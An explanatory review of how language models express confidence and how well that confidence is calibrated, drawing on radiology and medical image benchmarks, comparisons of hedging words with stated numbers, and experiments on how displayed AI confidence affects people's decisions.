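Suppose a model states 90% confidence in 100 answers and gets 60 right, then states 60% confidence in another 100 and gets 50 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 30 and 10 points, which average to an ECE of 0.20. The AUROC, the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one (counting ties as half), is 0.55. Evaluators need both measures, because a model that gave every answer the same confidence, like System B in the security-alert example, could still have an ECE of zero.

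### Radiology cases with the option of "I don't know"

In July 2026 the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India published results from RadLE 2.0 ("Radiology's Last Exam"). The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the test, in which sixteen models diagnosed 200 cases, rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 4, and could answer "I don't know". A panel of radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

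A correct diagnosis given with high confidence earns full points, which works out at 10 per case, and a wrong one loses the same number. "I don't know" scores zero. A model that answered every case with high confidence would need to be right about 69% of the time to match Claude Fable 5 and about 75% of the time to match the radiologists. At 50% accuracy it would score zero, the same as a model that answered "I don't know" 200 times.

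This rule penalizes bluffing, but it may not reward calibration. The Decoder describes matching gains and losses only for high confidence. If they also match at the lower levels, an answer with probability *p* of being right and *s* points at stake has an expected score of *s*(2*p* − 1). When *p* is above 50%, staking the most points gives the highest expected score. Unlike under the Brier score, a model that was 60% sure would then do best to claim top confidence, just as it would at 99%, and the middle of the scale would never be the best choice.

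The 0-to-4 scale is also a set of confidence labels. The Decoder's account gives no probability for a 3, so a doctor who saw a 3 could not tell how likely the model was to be right, just as with "high confidence". The laboratory could solve this by publishing how often each model was right at each level.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and came close to the radiologists, but Claude Fable 5 beat it on the combined score, so Claude Fable 5's confidence must have better matched how likely its answers were to be right. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at passing uncertain cases to a person. Several leading commercial models made many wrong diagnoses with high confidence. Open-weight models and models built for medicine tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. According to the research team, several models would have scored much better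 if they had declined to answer more often.

Accuracy has risen quickly. On the first version of the test, released in September 2025, the best model got about 30% of the cases right. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for board-certified radiologists. The first version deliberately concentrated on complex cases. A model that is overconfident on those could still be calibrated on the ordinary scans a hospital sees, so a hospital would have to repeat the test on its own mix of cases.

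The July results don't cover models released since, although the laboratory plans to keep adding new ones. It has not yet published the full scientific paper. Similar problems appear outside radiology. In *SciPredict*, a test of predicting the outcomes of scientific experiments, frontier models were about as accurate as human experts but poor at recognising which of their predictions were reliable.

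### Questions about medical images

Tests of smaller models give more detail because their designers asked the models to state their confidence as numbers and reported calibration and discrimination separately. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 2 billion to 38 billion parameters on visual question answering (VQA). The questions included which organ an image shows and whether it contains an abnormality.

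For their main comparison, Byun and colleagues asked each model every question 20 times and used the agreement between its answers as its confidence. All eight models were overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points. Larger models were usually more accurate but no better calibrated.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56.2% | 86.0% | 29.8 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.5% | 94.3% | 33.8 points |
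| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.1% | 95.4% | 30.4 points |

These models gave the same wrong answer again and again, so agreement between repeated answers is no guarantee of accuracy.

Stated numbers were overconfident too. Across the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, their ECE averaged 0.24 on closed questions, such as yes-or-no questions, and 0.42 on open ones. Neither stated numbers nor repeated sampling was consistently better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On open questions, Qwen3-VL-8B had an AUROC of 0.71 with stated numbers and 0.64 with repeated sampling, while InternVL3-8B had 0.61 with stated numbers and 0.76 with repeated sampling.

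The most discouraging result comes from *Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026), which tested two small models, MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on three sets of medical image questions of increasing difficulty. The table shows MedGemma's stated confidence before any extra training. The last column gives the Brier score it would have received if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

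| Question set | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 70.5% | 0.146 | 0.628 | 0.219 | 0.208 |
| PMC-VQA | 45.5% | 0.445 | 0.533 | 0.445 | 0.248 |
| MedXpertQA | 23.8% | 0.656 | 0.486 | 0.617 | 0.181 |

MedGemma's accuracy fell from 71% on the easiest set to 24% on the hardest. If nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence, its average stated confidence was about 85% on the easiest set and 89% on the hardest. On all three sets its stated confidence did worse than the constant, so a reader who knew only the model's past accuracy on similar questions would have done better to rely on that and ignore the stated figures.

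On MedXpertQA, verbalised confidence couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones under any of the five methods that Senoglu and colleagues compared, including their own training method. The AUROC stayed between 0.48 and 0.51 for both models.

That result is weak evidence about larger or more accurate models. The two models got roughly four out of five MedXpertQA questions wrong, and Senoglu and colleagues conclude that accuracy this low left too little signal for any form of verbalised confidence. On OmniMedVQA, where MedGemma was right more often, their training raised its AUROC from 0.63 to 0.93, so even a small model can give informative confidence numbers on questions like those it was trained on. The MedXpertQA result shows that a model can give fluent, confident numbers with almost no ability to distinguish its good answers from its bad ones.

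The same experiments show that the ECE can be misleading by itself. On OmniMedVQA, a method that prompts the model repeatedly and combines the answers had an ECE of 0.050, far better than the 0.184 from the new training. It did this by clustering its confidence numbers near the average accuracy, and its AUROC was only 0.69. The trained model had a clearly better Brier score, 0.111 against 0.196.

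### Words and numbers from the same models

These results support using words instead of numbers only if the same models do better with words. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared the two on factual questions. They told models to hedge when unsure, asked them separately for a confidence number from 0 to 100, and measured how consistent the models' answers were under repeated sampling.

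Tao and colleagues trained a small language model to score how confident hedged sentences sound. Crowdworkers rated 10,000 machine-written expressions, and the model learned to predict the average rating. Its typical error was about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with nearly 14 for GPT-5 when asked for the rating directly.

Tao and colleagues kept only the ratings close to a reference average for each level of confidence, which removed about three-quarters of the 50,000 they had collected. The hedging scores therefore represent a typical reader and leave out most of the disagreement found in the reading experiments.

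The table shows results for two OpenAI models on three sets of questions. Each cell gives the ECE (lower is better), followed by the AUROC (higher is better).

| Model and questions | Hedging words | Stated number | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini, SimpleQA | 0.34 / 0.81 | 0.29 / 0.81 | 0.26 / 0.73 |
| gpt-5-mini, NQ-Open | 0.21 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.74 | 0.13 / 0.71 |
| gpt-5-mini, PopQA | 0.23 / 0.67 | 0.33 / 0.79 | 0.11 / 0.81 |
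| gpt-oss-120b, SimpleQA | 0.63 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.73 | 0.34 / 0.78 |
| gpt-oss-120b, NQ-Open | 0.24 / 0.68 | 0.31 / 0.71 | 0.21 / 0.68 |
| gpt-oss-120b, PopQA | 0.25 / 0.72 | 0.31 / 0.74 | 0.22 / 0.78 |

Hedging words had a lower calibration error than stated numbers in four of the six comparisons. Stated numbers separated right answers from wrong ones better in five, and the sixth was nearly a tie. If a developer can check the system against outcomes, the second result matters more, because poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination between right and wrong answers. Repeated sampling had the lowest calibration error throughout, but it requires running the model several times.

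The calibration figures aren't perfectly comparable, because Tao and colleagues left out refusals when they calculated the ECE. If a model refused more questions under one prompt than another, the two figures cover different sets of questions. For the AUROC, they counted a refusal as zero confidence.

The instruction to hedge also mattered. Without it, the AUROC of gpt-oss-120b's wording on SimpleQA was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Developers who want useful hedges therefore have to ask for them, as they do for numbers.

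Tao and colleagues still make a serious case for expressing confidence in words. Users rarely ask for a confidence score, and a hedge fits naturally into an ordinary answer. Hedging also doesn't require token probabilities (the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next piece of text), which many commercial providers hide, or repeated sampling, which is slow and expensive. The researchers argue that hedging can compete with the other methods when prompts are well designed, and that further training can improve it.

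Most of these advantages apply equally to a stated number, which comes from the same single answer and needs no access to the model's internals. Senoglu and colleagues, who favour verbalised confidence because it is practical, use numbers. Words are more natural, but that matters less in a radiology report or a threat assessment, where the designer sets the format and the reader doesn't have to ask for a number.

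In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared 24 methods that estimate a model's uncertainty from its visible output alone. They tested the methods on four models and four sets of questions, and no method was best in every test. Methods that compare several possible answers generally did well, as did those that combine different signals.

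In one method, the model gives a probability for each candidate answer and for "none of the above", and the probabilities must add up to 1. For example, the model might give Paris 0.62, London 0.18, Berlin 0.05 and none of these 0.15. A radiologist comparing possible diagnoses could use such a list. If the list used words such as "likely", "possible" and "doubtful" instead, the radiologist couldn't add them up to check whether they leave room for another diagnosis.

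However, asking for several candidate answers isn't a reliable fix. In Byun and colleagues' tests, it reduced the ECE on open questions from 0.42 to 0.36, which is still high. A related method tested by Senoglu and colleagues, which averages confidence over several answers, raised MedGemma's ECE on OmniMedVQA from 0.15 to 0.40 and cut its accuracy from 71% to 46%.

Wang and Zhang's main objection to verbalised confidence applies to both words and numbers. Training shapes how confident a model sounds, so its stated confidence may reflect a style of communication more than the chance that the answer is right. Stated confidence can also change with the wording of the prompt.

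### Wording and internal confidence

Stated confidence may partly reflect style, so researchers can compare it with signs of uncertainty inside the model. Agreement between the two is called faithfulness. Unlike calibration, faithfulness does not depend on whether the answer is right. A model that says "definitely" and gives the same wrong answer every time is faithful but badly calibrated. If its answer changed each time, it would be unfaithful.

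Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, measured faithfulness in seven models, mostly reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before answering. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated how decisive the wording of each step was from 0 to 1. The researchers estimated internal confidence in three ways. The first combined token probabilities with the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally while producing text), and the second used token probabilities alone. For the third, they restarted the reasoning just before a given step, generated ten continuations and counted how many agreed with the original step. The faithfulness of a step is then:

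faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|

The table shows two of the models on mathematics olympiad problems (AIME) and on a much harder set of expert questions (HLE).

| Model and questions | Accuracy | Decisiveness | Hidden-state estimate | Token-probability estimate | Sampling estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, AIME | 62.8% | 0.834 | 0.763 | 0.909 | 0.734 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, HLE | 6.3% | 0.680 | 0.714 | 0.726 | 0.653 |
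| QwQ-32B, AIME | 86.9% | 0.753 | 0.885 | 0.795 | 0.787 |
| QwQ-32B, HLE | 11.2% | 0.545 | 0.820 | 0.607 | 0.700 |

Both models used less decisive wording on the harder questions, but their wording changed much less than their accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-8B's accuracy fell by 56 percentage points, while its decisiveness fell by only 0.15. Estimates of its internal confidence fell by 0.05 to 0.18, so wording that matched those estimates perfectly would still have been far too confident.

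That comparison is limited because the decisiveness and confidence figures are averages over the reasoning steps, while accuracy refers to the final answer. A model can get many routine steps right and still reach the wrong conclusion. Even so, a reader who takes confident-sounding reasoning as evidence for the final answer would be misled.

The three estimates also differ. For QwQ-32B on the expert questions, they range from 0.61 to 0.82, so whether its wording was slightly or greatly too cautious depends on which estimate the researcher chooses. Gani and colleagues warn against relying on any single one. They also found that training a model to reason didn't by itself make its wording more faithful, and that prompts which had helped ordinary language models mostly failed with reasoning models.

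### What a phrase means when a model writes it

A model's phrases could still be informative if it used them consistently but differently from people. Duan, Liu and colleagues tested this in a 2026 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*. They first built a table of 115 phrases from earlier research on how people interpret them, with an average of 336 human ratings per phrase. The table gives "definite" a value of 0.99, "very likely" 0.853, "likely" 0.655 and "unlikely" 0.198.

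The table is a rough guide to how people interpret its phrases. Many of the phrases have only 27 ratings, and some values come from a seven-point confidence scale that the researchers rescaled to 0–1. The table also gives "impossible" a value of 0, although Vogel and colleagues' review, one of its sources, found an average reading of 7%.

Duan and colleagues then gave models the list of phrases and asked them to use similar ones when answering questions. They replaced each phrase with its human value, averaged the values if an answer contained several, and checked whether right answers scored higher than wrong ones. The human values did better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the AUROC was 0.41, meaning that the model's more confident phrases tended to accompany its wrong answers.

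Their method, VOCAL, learns a separate table for each model from answers that a grader has already marked. Each phrase *i* gets an adjustable value *c*ᵢ between 0 and 1. The confidence *c* of an answer is the average value of its phrases, and *z* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The method adjusts the values to make this loss as small as possible on average:

loss = −*z* log *c* − (1 − *z*) log(1 − *c*)

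This loss is the logarithmic score. If each answer contained only one phrase, the loss would be smallest when each phrase's value equaled the share of its answers that were right. For example, if a model wrote "very likely" in 100 answers and 36 were right, the best value would be 0.36. When answers contain several phrases, the method has to find values that work well together.

Rare phrases are a problem because a few lucky or unlucky answers can move their values a long way. VOCAL therefore adds a penalty when similar phrases have different values:

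penalty = γ Σ *W*ᵢⱼ(*c*ᵢ − *c*ⱼ)²

*W*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of two phrases, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. A phrase with plenty of data can keep an unusual value, but the penalty pulls a rare phrase's value towards those of similar phrases.

By default, VOCAL measures similarity by the overlap in three-unit sequences. For phrases this short, the units are presumably letters, so the penalty depends on spelling rather than meaning. "Likely" and "unlikely" share four of their six distinct letter triples, a similarity of 0.67. "Likely" and "very likely" score only 0.44, and "likely" and "probable" score zero. The penalty would therefore pull "likely" more strongly towards "unlikely" than towards "very likely" or "probable". The penalty is weak at the default setting, but it affects rare phrases most.

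The fitted tables generally separated right answers from wrong ones better than the human table did. For GPT-4o on the mathematics problems, the AUROC rose from 0.41 to about 0.60. Reversing the human order would have given 0.59, so nearly all of that gain could come from learning that more confident phrases tended to accompany wrong answers. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the fitted table reached 0.70 for GPT-4o and 0.72 for Qwen2.5-72B.

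Duan and colleagues compare the values fitted to GPT-4o on SciQ with the human ones.

| Phrase | Fitted to GPT-4o | Human value |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 1.000 | 0.920 |
| Confident | 0.839 | 0.900 |
| I think | 0.710 | 0.630 |
| Almost certain | 0.677 | 0.920 |
| Very likely | 0.355 | 0.853 |
| Likely | 0.000 | 0.655 |

If the results are taken at face value, an answer that GPT-4o called "very likely" had about a one-in-three chance of being right, and one it called "likely" had no chance. A person who read "very likely" as 85% would then add about 0.25 to their expected Brier score through decoding error, which is about the total expected score of someone who always stated 50%.

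The fitted values probably shouldn't be taken so literally. To three decimal places, all the published ones are multiples of 1/31, with 0 and 1 at the ends, which suggests that the researchers rescaled them after fitting. If so, they give an order and relative distances but not probabilities. There was also little training data, only 300 questions from each set. If a phrase appeared in only ten answers and its true accuracy was 80%, the observed accuracy would typically be off by about 13 percentage points. The human table already worked reasonably well for GPT-4o on SciQ, which would be surprising if the model had often used "likely" for wrong answers.

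The evidence that models use phrases differently from people is stronger than the evidence for any one value. A table fitted to one model's answers also worked fairly well on another's, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.72 on SciQ, so the models use the phrases in somewhat similar ways. But most of the models tested, including GPT-4o, are several generations old, and newer ones may use the phrases differently.

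Understanding a confidence phrase and using it accurately are separate abilities. In Tao and colleagues' test, GPT-5's ratings of how confident a sentence sounded came within about 14 points of the human average. A model could know how people understand "very likely" and still attach the phrase to answers that are right only half the time. An evaluator would not find this problem by asking the model to define its terms.

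VOCAL gives some support to both sides of the argument over stating confidence in words. A model's phrases can contain information about whether its answers are right, and software can recover that information from a single answer with little computation. But the reader of a report doesn't have the fitted table and will use the ordinary meaning of the words. A developer who has marked enough answers to fit the table could use it to print a number instead, after checking that number against new outcomes. The marked answers would need to come from the system's own field, since Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the meanings of phrases vary between subjects and cultures.

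## Experiments on decisions made with AI confidence shown

Even a well-calibrated number helps a patient only if it leads the doctor to a better decision. *Rel-A.I.* (2024) similarly argues that testing whether a model's wording is calibrated doesn't show how much people will rely on it. Researchers measure this reliance by giving people a task, showing them AI advice with or without a statement of confidence, and recording what they decide.

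### Trust, reliance and accuracy

These experiments measure trust (what people report about the AI, usually on a rating scale), reliance (whether they act on its advice) and accuracy (whether their final answers are right). *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks at cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. It measures over-reliance as how often the person switched to the AI's answer when the AI was wrong, and under-reliance as how often the person didn't switch when the AI was right. A display that makes people follow the AI more often, whether it is right or wrong, reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance, so accuracy may hardly change.

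*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), a study of ways to present AI uncertainty, shows that AI advice can strongly influence people whether it is right or wrong. Participants working alone judged 53% of cases correctly, while the AI was right on 12 of the 15 cases. After participants saw the AI's predictions, their accuracy rose on the cases it got right and fell on the ones it got wrong.

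*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested several displays on RAVEN, a set of abstract visual puzzles. People working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and those who saw the AI's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding the AI's probability, a heat map or an explanation written by a language model didn't significantly improve accuracy further. Trust ratings didn't differ significantly between displays either, but reliance seemed to differ. People who read explanations agreed with 84.2% of the AI's correct answers and recovered from 16.2% of its errors. For people who saw probabilities, the figures were 75.8% and 37.5%.

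Which pattern is better depends on how often the AI is right. If both percentages count correct final answers, people would solve more puzzles with probabilities when the AI's accuracy is below about 72%, and more with explanations above that. Judging by its published test statistics, the study had only about 20 people per display, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from showing probabilities.

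### Phrases and labels

Hedging can improve decisions. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions. When the AI's answers included a first-person hedge like the one in the title, participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right. They relied less on wrong answers but still followed some. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that an impersonal hedge, like "there is uncertainty, but", worked less well. The two hedges seem to express similar doubt, so some of the benefit probably came from the tone.

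Xu, Song and Lee used the word game Codenames to study an AI that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty in plain text. According to a co-author's summary, medium uncertainty gave better results than low or high uncertainty on every measure, whether or not the AI was accurate. If a developer treated this as a rule, the AI would always sound moderately unsure. Users might like that, but the AI's stated uncertainty wouldn't help them tell its good answers from its bad ones.

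In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues studied people's beliefs about an AI's answers rather than their decisions. Participants read a language model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions and estimated how likely the answers were to be right. They never saw the model's numerical confidence and had to judge from its explanations alone, according to an earlier version of the paper, *The Calibration Gap between Model and Human Confidence in Large Language Models* (2024). They tended to overestimate the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

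The researchers then changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence. People's estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that words can convey some of a model's uncertainty, but it doesn't show whether a printed percentage would convey more.

Confidence labels can also help or mislead people. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants chose an answer, saw a simulated AI's advice labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles. When it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, participants' accuracy improved by 20 percentage points. When it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence, their accuracy improved by only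 2 points.

Fregosi and colleagues call the first kind of advice calibrated and the second miscalibrated, but they use "calibrated" more strictly than usual, because a calibrated system can still make some confident mistakes. In this experiment, the "calibrated" labels always matched whether the answer was right, and the "miscalibrated" labels were always reversed. The 18-point difference therefore compares perfect labels with fully reversed ones, and most real systems would fall somewhere in between.

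The labels were most harmful when they showed low confidence in correct advice. People whose first answer was wrong accepted correct advice more often than not when it was labeled high confidence, but rejected it far more often than they accepted it when it was labeled low confidence. Their ratings of how useful the advice was also depended more on the label than on whether the label was justified. On a four-point scale, they rated high-confidence advice 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87, compared with 2.21 for "calibrated" and 2.09 for "miscalibrated" advice.

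Fregosi and colleagues chose labels because they consider them easier to interpret than percentages. They point out that one earlier study treated 75% as high confidence and another treated it as medium. That disagreement is at least as good an argument against labels, because a reader who sees only "high" can't know whether it means 75%.

None of these experiments had a group that saw the same confidence as a number, so they can't settle which format leads to better decisions. Fregosi and colleagues cite Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015) on how numerical and textual confidence affect clinicians' reliance on a system. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a finding by Zhao and colleagues in favour of categories, that showing uncertainty as ordered levels calibrated people's use of a model more effectively. The experiments with phrases and labels described above mostly tested members of the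 public, who lack a clinician's knowledge and responsibility for the outcome.

### Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Confidence Scores* that physicians should see an AI system's accuracy on past cases similar to the present one, instead of the overall accuracy that its makers often publish. They cite a study of 272 people in which showing accuracy on similar cases improved decisions, but stating overall accuracy did not. They add that accuracy on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was confident but wrong.

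*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) appears to have already described this study. It reports the same number of participants and five groups, and all four of its authors co-wrote the later article with one other person. The participants were American adults recruited online, not physicians. They looked at details such as a person's age, education and job and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year.

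After ten practice cases, each participant judged 40 people for a cash bonus and learned after each decision whether it was right. The AI was right on 32 of the 40. The researchers chose its errors so that its stated confidence was suitably low on half and misleadingly high on the rest.

The table gives each group's average score. The last three columns show the odds that participants followed the AI's advice, relative to people who saw the advice alone. A value of 2 means the odds were twice as high.

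| What participants saw | Score | AI right | AI wrong, low confidence | AI wrong, high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Advice alone | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Advice and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.31 |
| Advice and confidence in this case | 82.5% | 2.06 | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| Advice and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.23 | 0.55 | 1.88 |

Showing the AI's overall accuracy seems to have made people follow it somewhat more, whether it was right or wrong, although the increases for wrong advice were not statistically significant. People were right 78% of the time without help, so even following the AI every time would have raised their scores by only 2 percentage points.

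The two figures that varied from case to case helped people choose when to follow the AI. Both groups accepted more of its correct advice and rejected more of its wrong advice when its confidence was low. On average, they scored higher than either people or the AI alone. The gain was small, at one or two more correct answers out of 40.

That gain is also less certain than it looks. Only the last two groups scored significantly higher than the people without AI, and the researchers recruited the no-AI group separately instead of assigning people to it at random. The fairer comparison is with people who saw the advice alone. Compared with that group, scores were 3.5 points higher with the confidence figure and 2.5 points higher with the similar-case figure. By a rough calculation from the published results, these gains are about 2 and 1.5 times their standard errors, so the 2.5-point gain could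 easily be due to chance.

When the AI was confidently wrong, showing people the similar-case figure nearly doubled the odds that they would follow its advice, compared with showing no figure. The confidence figure almost tripled those odds, so the similar-case figure may have done less harm, but Behzad and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. These results don't support the claim that the similar-case figure was especially valuable in such cases.

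The study does not favour words over numbers either, since the similar-case figure is itself a number. It came from a second model, trained to sort people into groups by where the AI tended to make mistakes. Participants saw the share of each group that the AI had judged correctly, such as 82.5%. This share is an observed frequency, so readers can easily understand where it comes from. Recalibration also uses observed frequencies to correct stated probabilities.

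Participants' reliance on the AI changed a lot, but their ratings of how much they trusted and understood it didn't differ significantly between the groups. A hospital that tested a display by asking doctors whether they trusted it could miss such a change.

### One score for the answer or one for each part

A language model's answer can contain several claims, some much better supported than others. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether people do better with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or a score for each word. Their analysis covered 192 graduates without medical jobs, who each received eight difficult medical questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

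| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 65.7% |
| For the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 61.7% |
| For each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 64.6% |
| For each word | 89% | 57% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, and all three groups that saw uncertainty scored slightly lower than the group that didn't. Word-level scores, shown as red shading, raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. People accepted more of both its right and wrong answers, so the two effects cancelled out.

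People checked less when they saw a confidence score for each reasoning step. They opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no scores, and searched the web less often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display was clear enough for people to judge the answer's reliability without looking elsewhere. Less checking would be welcome if the scores were trustworthy, but language models are often overconfident, and checking is a reader's best protection against that. Participants who saw the scores were also less confident in their own final answers.

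The scores may explain why accuracy didn't improve. The researchers chose not to select answers with good uncertainty estimates because they wanted to reflect what current methods produce. They also balanced the questions for whether the AI was right and for how much uncertainty it stated. If they balanced the two independently, high uncertainty scores were no more common on wrong answers than on right ones, so the scores couldn't have helped anyone decide better. The displays also differed in their graphics and in how the model estimated its uncertainty, so the results can't be attributed to the level of detail alone.

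### A test with five medical experts

In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), Wang, Duell and colleagues tested medical experts on a task closer to their work. Five experts looked at nine images of blood cells, each shown with an AI's classification and an uncertainty score, and rated how much they agreed with the classification. The AI was wrong on six of the images, and the experts agreed with it in 12 of the 30 responses to those images (40%). The researchers conclude that uncertainty scores alone aren't enough to correct overconfidence in the AI.

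The experiment shows that medical experts can accept wrong advice when shown an uncertainty score, but five participants are too few to establish how often this happens. If the 30 responses were independent, a 95% confidence interval around the 40% would run from about 23% to 59%. The true uncertainty is greater because one careless expert or one especially deceptive image would affect several responses.

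The test also couldn't show whether the scores helped, because every expert saw them and there was no comparison group without scores. Half of the AI's errors had low uncertainty scores, which gave experts who trusted the scores more reason to agree with the AI on those images. In a larger test on blood cell images, the score separated right predictions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.93, so confident errors would probably make up a smaller share of the mistakes in ordinary use.

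Next, the experts saw an explanation of which parts of the image made the prediction uncertain. Their confidence tended to rise when the AI was right and to fall when it was wrong and its uncertainty score was high. When it was wrong but the score was low, the effect was mixed, and in four responses the experts became more confident in a wrong answer. They explained that the AI's sources of uncertainty matched their own, which evidently made them more willing to accept its conclusion.

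### Why a better number may leave the decision unchanged

People sometimes ignore a number because they think they know better. A study of loan predictions by He and Buijsman used analogies to explain what the AI's stated accuracy meant. The analogies can make the figure easier to understand, but they didn't lead people to rely on the AI appropriately. The researchers suspect that participants overestimated their own ability, and a clearer number can't correct that unless people also see how accurate their own predictions have been.

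Ignoring the number can also be the right choice. Someone should override the AI only when its answer is less likely to be right than their own. On the RAVEN puzzles, people working alone were right about a quarter of the time, so an average participant should have followed the AI whenever its probability of being right was above roughly 25%. Better calibration would rarely have changed that decision. In the income experiment, people and the AI were about equally accurate, so whose answer a participant should trust could depend on the AI's confidence in each case. This may be why the confidence figure seemed to help there but brought no clear gain on the puzzles.

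A doctor may also have no decision threshold to compare the AI's confidence with. Participants in most of these experiments only had to pick the answer they thought most likely. In a yes-or-no task with no other information, they should accept the AI's answer whether its confidence is 55% or 95%, so such a task can show little of the value of a precise probability. Medical decisions often depend on much smaller risks. If an AI is 95% confident that a breast lesion is benign, and cancer is the only alternative, the patient has a 5% risk of cancer. BI-RADS recommends a biopsy above 2%, so a doctor who accepted "benign" because the AI was 95% confident would skip a recommended biopsy.

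Some scores can't be compared with a threshold. In a lung cancer example, Wang, Duell and colleagues' method gives a prediction an uncertainty of 0.916. The score reflects how badly the system reconstructed the patient's data, with more weight on the details that mattered most to the prediction. It may help rank cases, but it doesn't mean the prediction has a 91.6% chance of being wrong, and a doctor can't convert it into a risk.

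Finally, readers may not be able to tell what the number refers to. In interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to its users, one participant found an overall performance figure "too general" because he wanted to know why a self-driving car was slowing down at that moment. A single score for a long answer has a similar weakness, since it doesn't show which claim is doubtful. In the lung cancer example, the method attributed about half of the uncertainty to one item, the patient's "yes" when asked whether he smoked. An oncologist who saw this said doctors would need to know how much he smoked. With only the overall score, she would have known to be careful but not what to ask the patient.

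## Why professionals distrust unquantified judgements

Professionals complained about vague expert reports long before AI systems wrote any. In 1923 Charles Enfield, a radiologist in Kentucky, wrote that a report that doesn't explain what its findings mean "tells much, yet almost nothing". *Radiology reporting* (Brady, 2018), a review of how radiologists write, quotes him along with a later suggestion that the profession's logo should show "a weasel eating a waffle under a hedge", a joke about radiologists avoiding definite statements.

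### Hedging in radiology reports

In a survey that Brady describes, Lee and Whitehead asked radiologists and other doctors what they understood by phrases common in radiology reports. One was "clinical correlation recommended", which means the referring doctor should interpret the scan in light of the patient's condition. Both groups generally understood it that way, but 26% of the radiologists and 28% of the other doctors thought it was meaningless, a hedge or an attempt to shift responsibility.

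That complaint is more about responsibility than probability. If a report read "60% likely, clinical correlation recommended", the referring doctor would know more but might still feel that the radiologist had passed the work on to them. Brady accepts that uncertainty is sometimes unavoidable and quotes the advice to "get off the fence or explain why you are on it", but he doesn't ask for percentages.

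Referring doctors also want to see what a conclusion rests on. In 1995, McLoughlin and colleagues asked 100 of them to choose between three styles of report. For a normal chest X-ray of a patient without chest symptoms, they most often chose the single word "normal". If the patient had symptoms, they preferred a description of the findings, even though the conclusion was the same. In 2009, Plumb and colleagues found that only 31% of hospital consultants considered "normal examination" sufficient. In a 2011 survey by Bosmans and colleagues, half the referring clinicians thought the radiologist might not have looked at a feature that the report didn't mention, a doubt that printing "99% normal" wouldn't settle.

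Readers don't always benefit from the format they prefer. In 2005 Sistrom and Honeyman-Buck gave 16 senior medical students reports in free text or in a structured format. The students all strongly preferred the structured reports but didn't read them significantly faster or more accurately. In a survey of almost 150 clinicians, presented in 2017, readers chose the wrong diagnosis for 18.1% of unstructured reports and 6.2% of structured ones. However, the two formats described different kinds of scan, so the structured reports may have been easier.

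### Accountability after the event

A vague phrase makes it hard to show that its author was wrong. If an analyst writes that there is "a real possibility" of an attack, the phrase fits whether or not an attack happens. A single forecast of 70% also fits both outcomes, but an evaluator can check a series of such forecasts for calibration. To do the same with "a real possibility", the evaluator would need to know what probability the analyst meant.

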